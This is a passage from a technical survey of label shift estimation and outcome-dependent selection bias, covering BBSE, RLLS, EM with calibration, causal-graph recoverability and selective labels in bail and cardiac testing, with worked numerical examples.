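The target shares are usually unknown, but a classifier's predictions on unlabelled target inputs contain information about them. *Black box shift estimation*, or BBSE, is the method that Lipton and colleagues proposed for extracting it. Let ŷ be the class that a fixed classifier predicts. Since ŷ depends only on x, and x given y has the same distribution in source and target, ŷ given y does too. Therefore

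q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j).

We can count how often the classifier predicts each class in the target data, and use held-out source data to measure how often it predicts each class for examples of each true class. This gives one linear equation per predicted class, so there are as many equations as unknown class shares in the target.

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9, meaning that it detects 90% of ill patients, and a false positive rate of 0.2. If it predicts that 34% of target patients are ill, the true share q satisfies

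0.34 = 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q), so q = (0.34 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.20.

Almost half of the positive predictions are false. If half the source patients are ill but only 20% of the target patients are, the weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the ill and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the healthy. Epidemiologists were using this calculation for screening tests by 1966.

The correction can also raise the estimate. If the pneumonia classifier detects only half of all cases, and its false alarms in August were as numerous as the cases it missed, then 5% positive predictions in January imply that about 10% of patients have pneumonia.

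With more classes, solving for the weights directly is convenient. Let C be the *confusion matrix*, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source examples with predicted class i and true class j. Let μ be the vector of predicted class shares in the target. The equations become Cw = μ, and BBSE estimates w as C⁻¹μ, using sample frequencies for C and μ.

The confusion matrix must be invertible, which for two classes means that the sensitivity differs from the false positive rate. The classifier can be biased and inaccurate, but a weak one magnifies sampling errors. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the share of positive predictions changes the estimate by 0.01/0.7, or 0.014. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.5, the same error would change the estimate by 0.10.

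For k classes, n held-out source examples and m target inputs, Lipton and colleagues show that the total squared error of the weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(1/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m).

Here σ is the smallest singular value of C, which is zero if C is not invertible. Even for a perfect classifier, σ equals the share of the rarest source class. The proof also requires n to exceed 80 log n / σ². With ten equally common classes, that is about 91,000 examples for a perfect classifier and more for any other classifier. In practice, the method works with far fewer examples.

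Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, study the two-class case more closely. They replace the predicted class with any function g(x) whose average differs between the classes, and estimate the target share as

(mean of g in the target − mean of g in class 0) / (mean of g in class 1 − mean of g in class 0),

where both class means come from the source. They prove that no method's mean squared error can shrink faster than the larger of 1/n and 1/m. In the example, their formula gives a standard error of 0.030 with 1,000 labelled source patients and 1,000 unlabelled target patients. Unlimited target patients would only reduce it to 0.021, because the sensitivity and false positive rate are still estimates. In tests on five data sets, using a predicted probability for g was nearly always better than using the predicted class. The 95% confidence intervals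 contained the true share at least 95% of the time in every setting but one, where the figure was 94%.

Sampling noise can make an estimated weight negative, and training with a negative weight would reward errors on that class. Lipton and colleagues therefore set negative weights to zero before retraining the classifier. They also leave all weights at 1 if the confusion matrix is too close to non-invertible.

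### Shrinking uncertain weights

*Regularized learning under label shifts*, or RLLS, is a version of BBSE for small samples. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues write the weights as 1 + θ, so that θ = 0 means no shift, and choose θ to minimise

‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖,

where b is the change in the predicted class shares from source to target. The factor Δ reflects the uncertainty in C, so a poorly estimated confusion matrix pulls the weights towards 1. The resulting error bound does not require a minimum sample size.

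A second step shrinks the weights further, to 1 + λθ with λ between 0 and 1. In the example, λ = 0.5 turns weights of 0.4 and 1.6 into 0.7 and 1.3, which corresponds to a disease share of 0.35. The best λ depends on the number of target inputs. In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the source had 1,000 images in which five of the ten digits were rare, and the target was balanced. Unweighted training (λ = 0) was best with very few target images, an intermediate λ was best with 10 to 500, and full weights (λ = 1) were best with more than 1,000. The theory does not predict that an intermediate λ can be best, because its bound on the classifier's excess risk is linear in λ and so is always lowest at 0 or 1.

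Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found that RLLS was more accurate than BBSE in all their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But they warn that unweighted training sometimes beat both, and that real data usually violate the label shift assumption.

### Maximum likelihood

BBSE treats a patient with a predicted probability of 0.51 exactly like one with 0.99. An older method, which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002, uses the probabilities themselves:

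1. Take the source shares as a first guess at the target shares.
2. Correct the class probabilities of every target input with the formula above, using the current guess.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over the target inputs to get a new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the balanced source, 82% of patients with a positive prediction are ill, and 11% of those with a negative prediction. If the classifier reports exactly these two probabilities and 34% of predictions in the target are positive, the successive guesses for the share of target patients who are ill are 0.50, 0.35, 0.28, 0.25, 0.23, approaching 0.20. The BBSE estimate is also 0.20, as expected, because the probabilities contain no more information than the predicted class.

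The procedure is an *expectation–maximisation* (EM) algorithm. It searches for the shares that make the target inputs most probable by maximising the sum of log Σ w(y) p(y|x) over those inputs, and it does not need a model of the distribution of x. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) prove in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that this objective is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum.

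EM's weakness is that it depends on the classifier's probabilities being *calibrated*, meaning that 80% of the source patients given a probability of 0.8 are ill, and likewise for every other value. Modern neural networks are often overconfident. If the classifier reported 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.82 and 0.11, EM would treat its predictions as almost certain and estimate a share of 0.34, which is no better than counting positive predictions.

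A common remedy is *temperature scaling*, which divides the network's class scores by a constant fitted to held-out source data. Alexandari and colleagues found that a class's average predicted probability could still differ from its actual share. Their *bias-corrected* version also adds a fitted constant to each class's score. They use the average calibrated predictions, instead of the label frequencies, as the source shares in the EM formula. This ensures that EM estimates no shift when there is none, even if the calibration is imperfect.

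They compared the methods on artificially shifted data. The first two data sets in the table had strong random shifts. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The third data set consists of retinal photographs, and they raised the share of healthy eyes in it from 73% to 90%. The figures are median squared errors of the weights, averaged over classes, for the largest samples tested. BBSE and RLLS used average predicted probabilities instead of predicted classes.

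| Data | Calibration | EM | BBSE | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-10 | temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-10 | bias-corrected | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 1.72 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | temperature scaling | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | bias-corrected | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Retinal photographs | none | 0.057 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
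| Retinal photographs | bias-corrected | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.022 |

EM went from worst to best once the calibration included the class constants. RLLS still had a slightly lower error than EM on CIFAR-100 when the shift was mild and the sample large (0.073 against 0.088).

Correcting the probabilities with the EM estimates raised accuracy by almost 6 percentage points on the strongly shifted CIFAR-10 data and by almost 4 on the retinal photographs. The gain on CIFAR-100 was 24 points, but it was still 21 points when the shift was mild. Such a small change in the class shares can hardly explain a 21-point gain, so much of it probably has another cause.

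### Why the finer information helps

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that BBSE and maximum likelihood both replace x with a summary and reweight the source to make the summary's distribution match its distribution in the target. BBSE usually summarises x by the predicted class, while maximum likelihood uses all the predicted class probabilities.

With calibrated probabilities, both methods need essentially the same condition to identify the weights, which is that the confusion matrix built from average predicted probabilities is invertible. If this condition holds, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true weights. Its error is bounded by the sum of a term that shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of target inputs, and a term proportional to the calibration error on the source, which does not shrink as m grows. In an example with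 two normal distributions, the error was proportional to both the size of the shift and the miscalibration.

Garg and colleagues tested why maximum likelihood does better in practice by giving it only the probabilities that can be read off the confusion matrix, as in the EM example above. Its accuracy fell to roughly that of BBSE, so its advantage comes from using the classifier's full probabilities and not from maximising a likelihood. With the full probabilities, its mean squared error was between a tenth and a half of that of the other methods on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. BBSE is safer when there is too little labelled source data to calibrate these probabilities well, because the confusion matrix describes the classifier's errors even when its probabilities are wrong.

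### Testing the assumption

All these estimates assume that the distribution of x given y stays the same. Suppose the true share of ill patients in the target is 0.5, but the classifier's sensitivity there has fallen to 0.58 and its false positive rate to 0.10. The share of positive predictions is 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.34, as before, so BBSE still gives 0.20, and the error can't be detected from the predictions.

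Unlabelled data can reveal some violations. Under label shift,

q(x) = Σ q(y) p(x|y),

so the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes. If only the predicted class is available, this is a weak requirement. Any share of positive predictions between 0.2 and 0.9 fits some mixture. A continuous score is more informative, because its whole distribution has to fit.

Vaz and colleagues turn this requirement into a test. They find the mixture of the two source classes whose score distribution is closest to the target's, and simulate how large the remaining gap would be if the target were such a mixture. Lipton and colleagues suggest a similar check with kernels, which reweights the source inputs with the estimated weights and tests whether the feature means of source and target differ by more than sampling error. Either check could detect a new type of scanner that produces unfamiliar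 images.

However, a target can be a mixture of the source classes even when the label shift assumption is false. In one simulation by Vaz and colleagues, the source scores were normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for class 0 and 2 for class 1. In the target, 60% of examples belonged to class 1, whose mean stayed at 2, while the researchers varied the mean of class 0. The test had high power for most values of that mean, but not for 2, where all target scores look like those of source class 1. In that case, the test does not reject the assumption, and the estimated share of class 1 is 100% instead of 60%.

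Every test of this kind can also miss the problem in the patient example. Suppose the target inputs are distributed exactly as a mixture of 20% source ill and 80% source healthy patients, but 85% of target patients with a positive prediction and 32% of those with a negative one are actually ill. These rates produce the sensitivity of 0.58 and the false positive rate of 0.10. No test can detect the problem from the inputs alone, because their distribution is exactly what it would be under label shift. A random sample of 50 labelled target patients can reveal it, because the share of ill patients in the sample has a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.2.

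Unlabelled data also cannot settle whether label shift or covariate shift holds. If the prediction is all we know about each patient, covariate shift means that 82% of those predicted positive and 11% of those predicted negative are ill, as in the source. The share of ill patients in the target is then 0.35, rather than the 0.20 implied by label shift. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) makes the related point about statistical tests that a change in the distribution of x implies a change in the class shares only if x given y is fixed. The test for a shift that Lipton and colleagues propose, which compares the predicted class shares in source and target, therefore assumes label shift and cannot check it.

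A small change in p(x|y) need not ruin the result. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues show that such a change adds at most 2(1 + λ)d to their bound on the excess risk, where d is the average of |1 − p(x|y)/q(x|y)| over the target. But d depends on the target labels, which are unknown. In the patient example, d is 0.42 for the predictions alone. With full weights (λ = 1), the added term is then 1.7, which makes the bound useless because the losses only range from 0 to 1. *RLSbench* (2023) studies the more general setting in which p(x|y) may change along with the class shares, and mostly uses RLLS to estimate the shares.

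### Many classes and changing shares

Recent methods mainly address the uncertainty in the estimates. With many classes, each column of the confusion matrix may be estimated from a few hundred examples or fewer, and inverting the matrix magnifies the noise. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) treats both the matrix and the target shares as uncertain and computes a range of plausible values for each share. Its model also assumes that similar classes, such as cars and buses, have similar shares and receive similar predictions. This assumption helps most with rare classes, and if it is wrong, the bias it causes shrinks as the amount of data grows.

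*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu, 2025) adds a prior distribution over the shares to the EM method and learns the prior's parameters along with the shares. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, its estimates had up to 40% lower Kullback–Leibler divergence than those of earlier methods. For a version that processes data as they arrive, the improvement was up to 12%. The method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, and was consistently more accurate than EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at different levels of calibration and shift.

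Class shares may also keep changing after deployment, as when a camera network records different animals in each season. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, apply BBSE to each new batch of unlabelled data and use the estimated shares to update the model. They keep negative estimates because setting them to zero would bias the estimated risk. Over T rounds, the model's total excess risk relative to the best model for each round is at most of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V is the total change in the class shares. If V stays fixed, the bound on the average excess risk per round halves when T grows eightfold. If the shares keep changing at a constant rate, V grows in proportion to T and this bound does not shrink.

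### Continuous outcomes

When y is a number, such as blood pressure, the weight q(y)/p(y) is a function instead of a short list. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, derive the equation that it has to satisfy:

q(x)/p(x) = ∫ w(y) p(y|x) dy.

We can estimate the left side and p(y|x) from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. But solving for w is *ill-posed*, meaning that small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution. This happens because the integral averages w over all outcomes plausible at x, which smooths away the finer detail of w.

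For example, suppose y given x is normal with standard deviation s. If w contains a wave that repeats every 4s, averaging shrinks the wave to 29% of its height. A wave that repeats every 2s shrinks to 0.7%, so recovering it multiplies any error in the left side of the equation by about 140. If averaging removes some detail completely, that detail cannot be recovered and the equation has infinitely many solutions.

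Liu and Guo use a form of kernel mean matching, choosing w so that the weighted source inputs have nearly the same feature mean as the target inputs. They penalize rough choices of w and set its negative values to zero. To single out one solution, they assume that the true w has no component that averaging would erase, and only a small component that it would nearly erase. The parameter ι measures how strictly this holds. The error in the kernel's norm then shrinks as n^(−ι/(2ι+2)), the best possible rate under this assumption. When ι = 1, the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many examples.

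A regression that uses the estimated weights converges as fast as it would without a shift only if the number of labelled examples used to estimate the weights, raised to the power ι/(ι+1), is at least the number used for the regression. With ι = 1, and ignoring constants, a regression on 1,000 examples needs weights estimated from a million labelled source examples and as many unlabelled target inputs. Liu and Guo call this condition "somewhat stringent". Dividing the outcome into a few ranges would allow the simpler methods for classes, but only if the distribution of outcomes within each range stays the same.

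## Selection that depends on the outcome

Weights on x change how much each x counts, but not the outcomes recorded at that x. If selection also depends on y, as in the last of Zadrozny's four cases, the selected patients at a given x are ill more or less often than all patients in the population with that x, and this error remains in the weighted result.

In the patient study, older patients enrolled with probability 0.2 whether they were ill or not. In a *healthy-heavy* version of the study, younger patients enrol as before, but older patients enrol with probability 0.1 if ill and 0.35 if healthy, perhaps because the ill find it harder to travel. Then 30 of the 300 ill older patients and 70 of the 200 healthy ones enrol. The study still has 100 older patients, but their disease rate is 0.3 instead of 0.6. In an *ill-heavy* version, where the ill enrol in the hope of treatment, the probabilities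 are 0.3 for ill older patients and 0.05 for healthy ones. Then 90 ill and 10 healthy older patients enrol, and their disease rate is 0.9.

| | Selection on age alone | Healthy-heavy | Ill-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients enrolled | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Their disease rate in the study | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Overall estimate without weights | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Overall estimate with weights on age | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
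| True overall rate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Without weights, the shortage of older patients lowers the estimate by 0.12 in all three studies. The distorted rate among older patients lowers it by another 0.06 in the healthy-heavy study and raises it by 0.06 in the ill-heavy one. Weighting removes the error of 0.12 but multiplies the error of 0.06 by 2.5, the weight of an older patient. The total error therefore falls from 0.18 to 0.15 in the healthy-heavy study but rises from 0.06 to 0.15 in the ill-heavy one, where the two errors had partly cancelled before weighting.

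The reweighting identity still holds if the weight is P(s=1)/P(s=1|x, y). In the healthy-heavy study, this gives each ill older patient a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each healthy one 0.5/0.35 = 1.43, and the estimate is the correct 0.40. But estimating these weights requires outcomes for the patients outside the study.

### Why no check on x can detect it

All three studies enrol 400 younger and 100 older patients, so the inputs and the weights are identical. In each study, the weights average 1, the effective sample size is 320 and the weighted age mix matches the population exactly. A density-ratio estimator or a test for overlap gives the same result for all three.

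The recorded outcomes cannot show whether selection depended on the outcome either. Selection on age alone would produce exactly the same data if 30% of older patients in the population were ill. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) prove in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that any fitted model in which missingness depends on the missing values has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits the observed data equally well. They split the fitted model into two parts, one for the observed data and one for the missing values given the observed ones, and replace the second part with the version that holds under missing at random. The fit to the observed data stays the same because the second part never affected it.

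The two models differ only in what they predict for the missing values. In the healthy-heavy study, the missing-at-random model predicts that 30% of the 400 older patients outside the study are ill, but 270 of them (67.5%) are. A statistical test can favour one model over the other only if the analyst assumes a particular form for the distributions.

Mohan and Pearl (2018) show in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* that the missing-at-random assumption has testable consequences when more than one variable has missing values. Suppose a hospital knows every patient's age but lacks some blood tests and some scans. If the assumption holds, then among patients of the same age who had a blood test, the result is unrelated to whether they also had a scan. This test can refute the assumption but cannot prove it. No such comparison is available when only y is missing.

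As with label shift, a small random sample with outcomes can settle whether selection depended on the outcome. Mohan and Pearl mention drawing one from the people who did not respond. Among 50 older patients drawn at random from those outside the study that over-represented healthy people, about 34 would be ill, compared with 15 if selection had depended on age alone.

### From the observed rate to the true one

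In *Binary Classification under Sample Selection Bias*, the chapter with the checkerboard example, Matthias Hein works out how far selection can distort the labels at a given x. His *selection index* compares the chances of selection for the two classes. Writing b(x) for the index,

b(x) = [P(s=1|ill, x) − P(s=1|healthy, x)] / [P(s=1|ill, x) + P(s=1|healthy, x)].

It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero where selection does not depend on y, as under covariate shift. Let η(x) = 2P(ill|x) − 1, which is −1 if everyone at x is healthy and 1 if everyone is ill. If both classes have some chance of selection, the target value η_q follows from the source value η_p:

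η_q = (η_p − b) / (1 − b η_p).

For older patients in the healthy-heavy study, b is (0.1 − 0.35)/(0.1 + 0.35) = −0.56. The observed rate of 0.3 gives η_p = −0.4, so η_q is 0.2 and the true rate is 0.6. Odds give the same result more simply. The true odds of illness are the observed odds times the ratio of the healthy patients' chance of selection to the ill patients' chance. This gives (0.3/0.7) × (0.35/0.1) = 1.5, or a rate of 0.6.

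Selection can bias the estimated rate at x without changing which class is likelier. The best prediction at x changes only if selection favours the class that is more common in the source and the index is larger in magnitude than η_p. In the healthy-heavy study, 0.56 exceeds 0.4, so the best prediction for older patients changes from ill to healthy. A classifier that learns this predicts healthy for everyone and is wrong for 40% of the population, whereas the age rule is wrong for 30%. A weighted test on the study's data would wrongly favour predicting healthy for everyone, with an estimated error of 25%, compared with 45% for the age rule.

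In the ill-heavy study, the index is 0.71 and η_p is 0.8. The best prediction for older patients is still "ill", although the observed rate is 0.3 too high.

Hein also shows that if the index never exceeds δ in absolute value, the best classifier for the source has a target risk at most δ · Q above the lowest possible risk, where Q is the share of the target with |η_p| below δ. For the healthy-heavy study, this bound is 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28, and the actual increase is 0.10. The bound is small when few cases are near the decision boundary, which is consistent with the good results of kernel mean matching on breast cancer data with selection on the label. But the bound, like the formula for η_q, requires information about the selection probabilities that the selected data do not contain.

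### Large weights on doubtful labels

Knowing the overall chance of selection at x can make some predictions safe. Of the 500 younger patients, 400 enrolled and 80 of those were ill. Even if all 100 of the others were ill, only 36% of younger patients would be, so "healthy" is the better prediction however selection worked. In general, the prediction is safe if

|η_p| ≥ (1 − P(s=1|x)) / P(s=1|x).

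For younger patients, the right-hand side is 0.25 and |η_p| is 0.6. For older patients, the right-hand side is 4, which |η_p| cannot reach.

The weights are 0.625 for younger patients and 2.5 for older ones. Because they are inversely proportional to P(s=1|x), they are largest where the labels are least certain. Hein leaves this apparent contradiction for future work. Under covariate shift there is no contradiction, because the labels of rarely selected patients are too few but as reliable as any others. If selection depends on y, those few labels can also be badly distorted.

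Hein compared three ways of using the labels in an experiment with two overlapping clusters of points, one for each class. The learner also used unlabelled target inputs and favoured predictions that stay constant within a cluster. The first version used no weights, the second weighted the loss by the density ratio, and the third also dropped up to half the labels in each class, choosing those that failed a version of the safety condition. The table gives average error rates on the target over 20 runs, with the settings chosen by cross-validation.

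| Selection depends on | No weights | Density ratio | Density ratio, doubtful labels dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither x nor y | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| x only | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| both x and y | 7.6% | 7.5% | 5.3% |

When selection depended on y, weighting did not help but dropping labels did. Most of the harm came through cross-validation, which missed the best settings because the held-out labels were distorted too. Weighting the held-out losses did not correct this. With the settings that were best in hindsight, the three versions had error rates of 5.0%, 5.0% and 4.8%. Dropping labels did little harm when it was unnecessary, because the clusters were easy to tell apart and a few labels were enough. It would do more harm on data without such clear clusters.

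### What a causal graph can settle

An analyst cannot tell from the data whether selection depends on y, and so has to decide from knowledge of how the data came about. A causal graph records that knowledge by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effects and including the selection variable s. Two variables can be associated if an open path connects them. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a chain of causes, or on a common cause of two others, *blocks* the path through it. A common effect of two variables, called a *collider*, blocks the path through it unless we condition on the collider or on one of its effects.

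In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) prove that the selected data alone determine P(y|x) if and only if x blocks every path between s and y. In the original patient study, the only such path runs from enrolment through age to illness, and knowing age blocks it. The healthy-heavy study also has a direct arrow from illness to enrolment, which no variable can block.

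One direction of the proof is immediate, because blocked paths make P(y|x) equal to P(y|x, s=1). For the other direction, the proof uses two populations that match the graph and yield the same selected data but differ in P(y|x). In the simplest case, half the people at each x have y = 1, and selection depends only on y, with probability α if y = 1 and β otherwise. The proportion with y = 1 in the selected sample is then α/(α+β). A population with that true proportion, where selection does not depend on y, produces the same sample. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the same data are compatible with true proportions of 0.5 and 0.75, and a larger sample does not determine which is correct.

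The theorem applies when there are no further data and no assumptions about the distributions beyond the graph. Label-shift methods can recover P(y|x) under selection on y alone because they also use unlabelled target inputs and assume that the confusion matrix is invertible. Mohan and Pearl use the same matrix inversion in an example where people's income affects whether they report it, but everyone's work experience is recorded.

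Some quantities can be estimated correctly under selection on y alone, even without extra data. In the class-balanced sample of 400 ill and 400 healthy patients, the disease rates in both age groups are wrong, but the odds of illness are six times as high for older patients as for younger ones, as in the population. Selection preserves this *odds ratio* because it multiplies both groups' odds by the same factor. In the healthy-heavy study, selection distorts only the older group's odds, so the ratio falls to 1.7.

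### Conditioning on a common effect

Selection can create an association between variables that are independent in the population. Suppose half of a population lives near a clinic, half lives far away, and half of each group is ill. People who live nearby enrol in a study with probability 0.8. Those who live far away enrol with probability 0.8 if they are ill and 0.2 if they are healthy. Among the participants, 50% of the nearby people and 80% of the distant ones are ill. The association arises because enrolment is a common effect of distance and illness, and a person who enrols despite living far away probably has another reason to enrol, in this case illness.

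Selection on y alone also distorts P(y|x), even though x has no arrow to s. Because y is a common effect of x and the unrecorded causes of y, conditioning on s, an effect of y, associates x with those causes. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) point out in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* that randomisation does not remove selection bias. If a treatment's side effects make the sickest patients leave the trial, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, however well the researchers randomised them at the start.

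The same problem can arise when tests of whether a language model's written reasoning determines its answers keep only the questions the model answered correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) treats a correct answer as a common effect of relying on the written reasoning and of having a shortcut to the answer. Among correct answers, a model that did not rely on its reasoning is more likely to have had a shortcut, so reliance and shortcuts can look related even if they are independent at each level of difficulty. The paper's runs could not test this because they showed no detectable use of shortcuts.

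### Weighting on x and z together

This example again uses the doctors who leave out patients who look frail, but frailty is now recorded for everyone. The figures below produce exactly the study in which healthy patients are overrepresented.

| Older patients | Population | Of whom ill | Chance of enrolment | Enrolled | Of whom ill | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 400 | 280 | 0.05 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
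| Not frail | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 80 | 16 | 0.625 |

Given age alone, selection depends on illness. Given age and frailty, it does not, because frailty blocks the path between them. If z is a variable like frailty, we can weight by x and z together:

w(x, z) = P(s=1) / P(s=1|x, z).

The 14 frail and ill patients then count as 140, and the 16 other ill patients count as 10. The weighted number of older patients is 250, so their disease rate is 150/250 = 0.6, and the overall estimate is 0.40. The weighting reduces the effective sample size from 320 to about 114, because 20 patients have 40% of the total weight.

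The weights differ between patients of the same age, unlike under covariate shift, so even a model with a separate rate for each age group needs the weights or another correction that uses z.

One such correction averages over z. Bareinboim and colleagues show that if x and z together block every path between s and y, then

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, z, s=1) P(z|x),

where the sum runs over the values of z. The first factor comes from the selected sample and the second from data on x and z for the whole population. For older patients, this gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. The variables in z need not include every cause of selection, as long as they block every path.

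Boeken, de Kroon and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information*, turn this formula into a method they call *repeated regression*. They first regress y on x and z in the selected sample, then use that model to predict y for everyone in a sample of the population, and finally regress those predictions on x alone. The final model does not need z, which helps when z is hard to record. For example, doctors who choose patients for CT scans would need to write down every sign they acted on, such as pale skin or slurred speech, only while researchers collect the training data.

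They compared this method with weighting on 27,500 simulated data sets, covering all 550 graphs that fit their assumptions. The average squared error was 3.11 for a model that ignored selection, 2.01 for repeated regression and 4.91 for weighting with the true probabilities, which they clipped to limit the variance. A model trained on complete data had an error of 0.98.

Weighting did badly mainly where the selected sample had no examples. In the graphs where x affected selection, weighting had an error of 1.29 within the range of the selected inputs, slightly lower than repeated regression's 1.46. Outside that range, weighting's error was 13.75 and repeated regression's was 2.89. Repeated regression can extrapolate better because z helps predict y even at values of x where no outcomes were observed. The weighted test error was also misleading, because it was lower for the model that ignored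 selection than for repeated regression. Boeken and colleagues therefore recommend testing on an unbiased random sample if one is available.

Weighting on a variable that affects selection but does not block the path between selection and the outcome can give worse results than not weighting. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, simulated selection that depended on x, on a recorded variable z with no effect on y, and on a hidden variable with a correlation of 0.9 with the noise in y. In regions of x where at most 30% of cases were selected, 90% prediction intervals from an ensemble of neural networks contained the outcome 64.4% of the time without weights, but only 43.1% of the time with weights from the exact probabilities P(s=1|x, z).

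The reason is again conditioning on a common effect. A case that x and z make unlikely to be selected is selected only if its hidden variable is high, and then its noise is usually high too. In Howe's model, the noise averages 0.05 among selected cases that had a 95% chance of selection and 0.93 among those that had a 5% chance, and each of the latter gets 19 times the weight.

Neither covariate shift nor the assumption that x and z block every path can be tested from the selected data. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* extends the approach to causal effects with confounding, but it also needs unbiased data on x and z. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) handles covariate shift and selectively recorded outcomes together, but it also assumes that selection depends only on observed variables. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical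 Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, consider these requirements unrealistic for much medical data. National registries and censuses cover a few basic variables such as age, sex and income, while the reasons people seek care or join a study are harder to list and often missing from the population data. Their paper therefore gives only an upper bound on a model's error in the target, for cases where population data include only some of the variables behind selection.

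## Selection and shift in real data

Researchers cannot tell from selected data alone whether covariate shift holds. They need outside information, such as a census, later outcomes for the people left out, or the same experiment repeated elsewhere. Where they have had such information, covariate shift has rarely held exactly. It is least plausible when people use predictions of the outcomes to decide whose outcomes to observe.

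### Selective labels

US judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. Over 60% of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools to inform these decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The past cases available for training these tools show whether released defendants failed to appear in court, but not what detained defendants would have done if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this as the *selective labels* problem in 2017 and stressed that judges see information missing from the records.

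Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and half bring family to court. If released, 10% of those with family present would miss their trial, compared with 50% of the others. If the judge releases only the defendants with family present, the data show a failure rate of 10% for this record, while the true rate is 30%. Weighting by the record doesn't correct this, because all the released defendants get the same weight. If x also included family presence, selection would depend on x alone, but overlap would fail because nobody without family present is released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that overlap can fail in practice because some offenders may be ineligible for bail.

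Lakkaraju and colleagues, and Kleinberg and colleagues in a related study, used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random and some judges are more lenient than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes their method, called *contraction*, as a heuristic. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. The algorithm chooses ten more defendants to detain from the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known. The outcomes of the remaining 80 can then be compared with those of the stricter judge's 80. By this test, algorithms did better than some judges. But the test cannot evaluate an algorithm that would release any of the ten people the lenient judge detained.

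*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that many other methods for selective labels assume that the decision depended only on recorded covariates. The same difficulty arises in lending, where only approved applicants can repay or default, and in medicine, where a test confirms a disease only in patients a doctor chose to test.

### Heart disease and the decision to test

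*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions in which the heart suddenly gets too little blood. Doctors confirm it by catheterisation, an invasive test. Some forms show up clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), but others can occur with a normal one. A doctor who orders catheterisation despite a normal ECG usually has another reason, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood result. So among patients who are catheterised, a normal ECG can go with a high risk of disease.

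Their simulation shows how far this can go. The input x runs from 0 for a normal-looking ECG to 1 for a very abnormal one, and 70% of the ill have a form of the disease that is unrelated to x. Of the patients with this form, 90% have a warning sign that the model does not see, compared with 10% of everyone else. Doctors test 90% of patients with the sign and a share 0.05 + 0.85x of the rest. Bayes' rule then gives these disease rates:

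| Patients | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35% | 56% |
| Tested | 75% | 56% |
| Untested | 14% | 56% |

A model that perfectly learns the disease rates among tested patients ranks the untested patients worse than chance. Schubert and colleagues measure ranking by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than one without it. Chance gives 0.5, and the model's AUROC in the untested group was 0.378. Weights estimated from x left it at exactly 0.378 because they do not change the disease rate at any x. Weights from the true testing probabilities, which also depend on the warning sign, raised it to 0.638.

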